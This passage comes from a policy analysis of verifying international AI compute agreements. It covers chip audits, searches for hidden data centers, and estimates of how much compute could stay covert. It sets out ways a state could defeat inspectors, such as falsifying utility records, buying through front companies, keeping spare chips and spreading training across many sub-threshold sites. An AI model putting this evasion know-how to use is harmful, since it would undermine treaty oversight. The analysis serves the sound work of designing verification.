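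| Ordinary server memory | 2.5 million GB, at 2,000 GB per eight-chip server | Every data center |

Fast transceivers may be the best clue, because few buildings other than AI data centers need so many. Chillers and transformers have more uses elsewhere, but they are heavy, and somebody has to deliver and install them at a particular address.

Investigators find leads by matching deliveries to declared sites and asking about the remainder. Suppose a contractor bought 20 large chillers and installed eight at a declared data center. The other 12 may be at a hospital, in which case the contractor can show them to an inspector. If the contractor can't say where they went, investigators can ask the haulage company and the technicians who connected them. They would be more suspicious if the contractor had also bought 20,000 transceivers. Scher and Thiergart suggest following payments as well, since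 a covert AI project would be expensive and might leave a substantial money trail.

Bitcoin mining in China is a documented example. According to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*, Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. The machines do little besides mining, which was banned in China throughout, so buyers had no lawful place to use them there. The figures supported other evidence that mining had resumed, but they didn't show where the mines were, and some buyers may have resold the machines abroad. Company-1's purchases in the Supermicro case had the same limitation, since they pointed to a suspicious buyer but not to where the hardware ended up.

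Repairs could produce leads for years after the cluster is built. At the failure rates measured so far, about 0.45% to 9% a year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 45 to 900 faults a year. The owner of a hidden cluster can't easily use the manufacturer's warranty, because the manufacturer would see the serial numbers. Scher and colleagues therefore want authorities to monitor independent repair shops and informal resellers as well as smugglers. If a shop received a board that the registry listed as scrapped, investigators could ask who had sent it. The owner could avoid repair shops by keeping spares. A reserve of 1,000 chips would last just over a year at the highest failure rate and more than 20 years at the lowest.

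### Which records a state controls

The Malaysian search depended on the utility and the police. In a handover, both might answer to the government under inspection.

| Evidence | Does it need the declaring state's cooperation? | How the state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and gas meters | Yes | Delete the customer or record it as a smelter |
| Domestic equipment makers and repairers | Yes | Leave out the order or invoice a front company |
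| Foreign equipment makers | No, but it needs theirs | Buy through a third country or at home |
| Air permits | Not where they are public | Exempt the site |
| Informants and intercepted messages | No | Limit who knows and keep the site offline |

Foreign suppliers' records are the hardest for the declaring state to alter, but the state can avoid creating them by buying from its own manufacturers. China makes its own chillers, transformers and optical equipment, so foreign sales records would probably reveal less there than in a smaller country that imports them. Intelligence agencies can work without the state's permission, as Baker and colleagues point out, but third parties find it hard to verify what they report, so an intercepted invoice may convince only the government that presents it.

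Inspectors can test a utility's records by checking that the electricity entering the grid equals customer use plus losses in the wires, as it should. But electricity, like plutonium in solution, is measured in bulk, and nobody knows the losses exactly. On a grid that carries 100 gigawatts, an uncertainty of 0.1% is 100 megawatts, enough for ten clusters of 10 megawatts each. A state could delete all ten from its customer list, and the national total would still look normal.

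A balance for a small area is much more sensitive, which is why nuclear inspectors divide a plant into sections. If a substation supplies 50 megawatts and its listed customers use 40, line losses can't explain the gap. Inspectors could choose substations at random and install their own meters, so the state would have to falsify the customers' readings as well as the utility's totals. It could still do that by adding the missing 10 megawatts to a cooperative factory's bill, and inspectors would have to visit the factory to find out.

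## How much compute could stay hidden after both kinds of check?

An audit of the records limits how many chips can be missing in total. A search with satellites, power data and suppliers' invoices limits how many can run in one place without anyone noticing. A hidden cluster has to fit within both limits. Published estimates of how much compute could stay hidden still range from about 10,000 H100e to almost 3 million, partly because they measure different things.

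### Combining the count and the search

In the worked example, manufacturers delivered 1,000,000 chips to a country, and inspectors couldn't locate 8,000 of them. More could be missing, because some of the country's explanations may be false. Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 of the chips on the floor, 300 of the scrapped ones and 300 of the re-exported ones, and every check supports the country's account. For each group they can then put a 95% limit on the number of false entries:

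| Group | Chips | Missing chips the group could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Open items | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| On the floor | 940,000 | 940 |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | 300 |
| Re-exported | 10,000 | 100 |
| Under repair or in transit | 12,000 | 0, once all have arrived |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,340 |

This assumes that a check always exposes a false entry, and it covers only the chips that manufacturers recorded as delivered to this country. Smuggled chips would add to the total, as would any that a domestic factory did not record. For China, Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the unrecorded supply could matter far more than the open items.

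If the 9,340 missing chips were H100s running in one hall, their computing equipment would draw about 11 megawatts. That is just above the size at which Clymer's classifier recognised every site in its sample. If a search really could find every site above 10 megawatts, and it found none, the chips would have to be idle or in at least two places. More generally, if $H$ chips are hidden and at most $s$ of them can run unseen in one place, they need at least

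$$m = \frac{H}{s}$$

sites. If each site has an independent chance $d$ of exposure, the chance that all of them escape is $(1-d)^m$. With $d$ at 20%, a single site escapes 80% of the time, but ten sites all escape only 11% of the time.

What the searchers find also changes the accounts. If they discover 3,000 chips whose serial numbers are among the open items, the limit of 9,340 falls to 6,340. If the serial numbers aren't in any delivery record for the country, the open items don't change, but the receiving party has learned that the country has an unrecorded source of chips and should raise its estimate of the hidden stock.

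Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many sites both missed. Suppose satellite analysts find 12 undeclared sites, investigators working from purchase records find 10, and six sites are on both lists. The analysts found six of the investigators' ten, so they have probably found about 60% of all such sites. That puts the total at about 12/0.6, or 20. The two teams have found 16 different sites between them, so about four are still hidden. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. The method underestimates what remains if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous sites, because the overlap is then too large.

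### When both checks fail together

Suppose an audit misses a hidden cluster 20% of the time and a search misses it 30% of the time. If the two are independent, both miss it only 6% of the time. But a government that controls the customs service and the electricity utility could falsify the records on which both checks depend. Say that one concealing state in ten manages this, and that each check then fails 90% of the time. The chance that a hidden cluster escapes both becomes

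$$0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 13.5\%$$

This is more than double the original figure, and 60% of the clusters that escape belong to the one state in ten that falsified everything. The inputs are invented, but the result shows why collecting more records from the same government would help little. The receiving party needs evidence that the government can't edit, such as satellite images or the books of foreign manufacturers.

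Foreign companies' records would cover much less of China's stock than of most other countries'. Nvidia's official sales to China make up 23% of the rough total of 1.77 million H100e for the end of 2025. Huawei's output accounts for another 40%, and its records are in China. The other 37% is smuggled hardware, which Nvidia's records would list as sales to buyers elsewhere. An American lab that rents its chips would find it much harder to deceive anyone, since it controls neither the manufacturers' records nor the utility's.

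### Is a million chips the ceiling?

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them. If an owner does try, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect sites near the top of that range to be hard to hide. They say the range is very uncertain and active concealment needs more investigation. Baker and colleagues similarly expect detection methods to struggle with well-hidden sites with strong operational security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100e under water is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions.

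Koopmanschap and Barten estimate an upper limit from ownership data, in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e have no named owner. They expect that researchers could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million" H100e unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The number is a judgment, since it isn't based on a calculation of how much of the 4.5 million could be traced by researchers. It may be much too high as an estimate of missing chips. Outside China, most of the hardware with no publicly named owner probably belongs to smaller cloud companies, many of which could presumably show an inspector their chips right away.

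A million may be too low a ceiling, though. A chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, and the public figures for known owners are estimates. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100e wide, so Google's holding could differ from the central estimate by several hundred thousand H100e without any outsider noticing. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China is also well above a million, but the Chinese government may know where those chips are and could declare them.

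The figure is also a total, so it reveals little about the size of the largest single cluster. A million H100e in one place would be about as large as OpenAI's finished site in Abilene, and satellite images would reveal it long before an accountant noticed the chips were gone. The size of the largest hidden cluster therefore depends mainly on the search, while the records limit how many such clusters there could be.

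The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, when a million H100e was about 5% of the world's stock. If the untraceable share has stayed the same, the untraceable amount would have reached about 1.5 million H100e by the middle of 2026.

### Plan A's covert project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could divert before such a deal took effect. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and the median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

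The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that China is also competent at diversion and begins it a year before the deal. It covers what China could obtain without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials might therefore notice a gap, as with Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, and still be unable to prove what caused it. Some of the 1.5 million could be on record as unresolved discrepancies.

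The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The interval for hidden compute is then 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of about 1.5 million (0.75% of the total). These figures don't allow for the chance that someone finds the chips later. In the scenario's branch with a covert project, the project has only about 500,000 H100e.

A search could narrow the estimate considerably. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e would need about 100 megawatts, and one with 1.5 million would need about 300. If satellites find every site above 10 megawatts, the smaller project would need at least ten sites and the larger one at least 30. If each site independently had a 10% chance of being exposed, the smaller project would have a 35% chance of staying hidden and the larger one a 4% chance. Older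 chips would need more power, and so more sites.

The authors acknowledge that they are uncertain, that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal. One of them thinks a project of 500,000 H100e would very likely come to light within the scenario's decade. This author expects the same even without the lie detectors and new verification technology that the story assumes, but is less sure of it.

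| Estimate | H100e | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, site | 10,000–100,000 | Size of a hidden site that they can't exclude |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, total | About 1 million | Compute that public data might leave without a traceable owner |
| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | Compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000–2.8 million | Compute China could divert in the year before a deal, if the world has 200 million H100e |

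The AI Futures Project's upper figure is 1.4% of the world's compute, much lower than the 5% implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million. This is probably because Koopmanschap and Barten work from public data, whereas Plan A assumes a competent government that can investigate the supply chain. If so, access to the manufacturers' records would help more than most improvements in satellite imagery.

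### Should inspectors track chips or data centers?

Scher and Thiergart argue that verification should concentrate on the chips. Their first reason is that a state could hide the sites that matter. Even a cluster of 5,000 chips is a concern if several such clusters can train a model together, and they doubt that a cluster that size would have a reliable signature. The chips aren't physically distinctive, and inspectors can't rely on liquid cooling as a sign because some H100s are air-cooled. Hundreds of existing data centers already have enough power to house such a cluster, and newer chips will need less.

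Their next premise is that an AI agreement regulates what people do with AI chips, and that data centers are only a rough guide to where those chips are. If states had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, the list would include the ones that run their classified networks, which governments would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors would still find no AI chips on many visits.

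The last premise is that the supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, so inspectors could watch production far more easily than search a country. They conclude that tracking chips is the more useful approach against a well-resourced state, though they would also monitor data center construction. They think focusing on data centers may be enough within a single country, where the government faces weaker opponents.

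The argument is persuasive for new chips. But tracking can't recover chips diverted before it began, and the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate had all left the legal supply chain by the end of 2025. The premise about the supply chain is also weaker for Huawei's chips, which are made in China.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. They expect this search to fail before tracking does if the amount of compute needed for a violation keeps shrinking. Even so, they don't recommend that researchers concentrate on the search, because tracking and the monitoring of declared chips may be easier to improve.

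Scher and Thiergart anticipated this difficulty in 2024, when they urged governments to closely track H100 resales through 2025. They also suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centers. There is still no shared record of resales, so each year adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would have to find by searching.

### Chips spread over many small sites

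A state could also divide its chips among so many sites that none looks important. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results over connections slower than those inside an ordinary cluster. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers, though it used its own fast network. Baker and colleagues say the growing success of distributed training is a challenge for detection.

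*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the threat that secret training networks spread across several sites pose to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI. The draft makes owners register any cluster above 16 H100e. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. A secret training network would therefore already be illegal under the draft. But every site in it could be below the limit, so an inspector who found one would see what looked like a legal installation, and the owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

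A MIRI researcher built a simulator to find out how serious this was, extrapolating from published experiments to much larger training networks. MIRI then added a second limit to the definition: 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but is less than a third as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a limit on speed alone would allow about 50 A100s in one unregistered cluster, while the memory limit allows 16.

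MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. Nobody has trained a model on a network of that kind at that scale, so the actual increases could be larger or smaller.

Spreading chips out makes them harder to find but doesn't change how many are missing from the records. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites. At the limit of 16 H100e per site, 20,000 sites would hold 320,000 H100e, and the owner would have had to keep all of them out of the initial count. A member of the MIRI team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the agreement. That would fill between 625 and about 31,000 sites, so whether the network is feasible depends on how many chips the first count missed.

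Staff are another weakness, because technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and any of them might report it. For a network to have an even chance of staying secret, the exposure risk at each of its $m$ sites can be no higher than

$$d = 1 - 0.5^{1/m}$$

For 20 sites this is 3.4%. For 20,000 sites it is 0.0035%, or about one in 29,000. The formula assumes the risks are independent, but a state that controls its police and press could suppress reports from all the sites at once. A technician might also see nothing suspicious about 16 chips.

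MIRI concludes that secrecy would be highly unlikely, and that seems right for tens of thousands of sites. Its argument is weaker for the 20 sites of 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart, because far fewer people would know about them. But each of those sites would be hundreds of times over the registration limit, so finding one would prove a violation. An inspector who found 16 chips would still have to connect them to the rest of the network. MIRI hopes that challenge inspections would reveal such links, but the draft allows only 20 a year in each country, so inspectors would need good leads.

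### Does the remainder matter?

One way to judge a hidden stock is to work out how large a model it could train. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100e could perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 100 days. That implies a faster rate per chip than the one used earlier to compare treaty limits, which was 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. The table gives both:

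| Hidden stock, H100e | Operations in 100 days, slower rate | Operations in 100 days, Epoch AI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 100,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 500,000 | $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 1,500,000 | $5.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ |

The proposed limits on a single training run range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. Training on 10,000 hidden chips would exceed the lowest limit within days but would take years to exceed the highest. Training on 500,000 hidden chips would exceed all the limits within 100 days, provided their owner could get the chips to work together efficiently.

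Some people worry less about compute that stays hidden because it would be small compared with everyone else's. In Plan A, 500,000 H100e would be 0.25% of the world total, and the monitored stock keeps growing. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A co-author writes that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't give its owner much geostrategic advantage under the plan. Scher and Thiergart describe the reasoning behind this view, which is that whoever has the most compute will tend to have the most capable AI, so if the danger lies in being ahead, watching the largest users may be enough.

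The same author is more worried about such a project under Plan S, an alternative with a much longer halt, because declared AI would not advance while the hidden project improved its algorithms. By 2040, that project might need only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute for the same result and be a few years from automating AI research.

A commenter who favours dismantling the chip factories disagrees, arguing that Plan A is the more vulnerable of the two because a secretly developed AI could exploit the huge clusters and robot factories the plan allows. Without them, a covert project would have to build its own industry, which others would notice. The commenter puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%, and adds that most GPUs probably break after about five years of use.

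The measured failure rates don't support that last claim. If 0.45% of the chips failed each year, 98% would still work after five years, and if 9% failed each year, about 62% would. Failures may become more common as chips age, and each one would shrink the stock of an owner who can't buy spares, but a receiving party shouldn't assume that a hidden stock will wear out by itself.

Better algorithms could also outweigh the failures. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If $N$ chips fail at a yearly rate $f$ and algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, the stock after $t$ years is worth

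$$N\,[g(1-f)]^t$$

of today's chips. With $g$ at 3 and $f$ at 9%, 10,000 chips would be worth about 200,000 after three years. For the stock to lose value at that failure rate, algorithms would have to improve by less than about 10% a year. The danger from a fixed number of hidden chips thus depends heavily on whether an agreement also slows research, and on whether new methods reach the covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects. Another group would verify how parties use their declared chips, and inspectors would need a reliable count of those chips to do that.

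Even if governments agreed on how much compute could stay hidden, they could still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, rather than findings by seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed the most intrusive checks. Negotiators of a compute agreement could make the same trade by regulating only clusters large enough for inspectors to find reliably. With today's public methods, the threshold would be roughly 10,000 H100e, more than 600 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.
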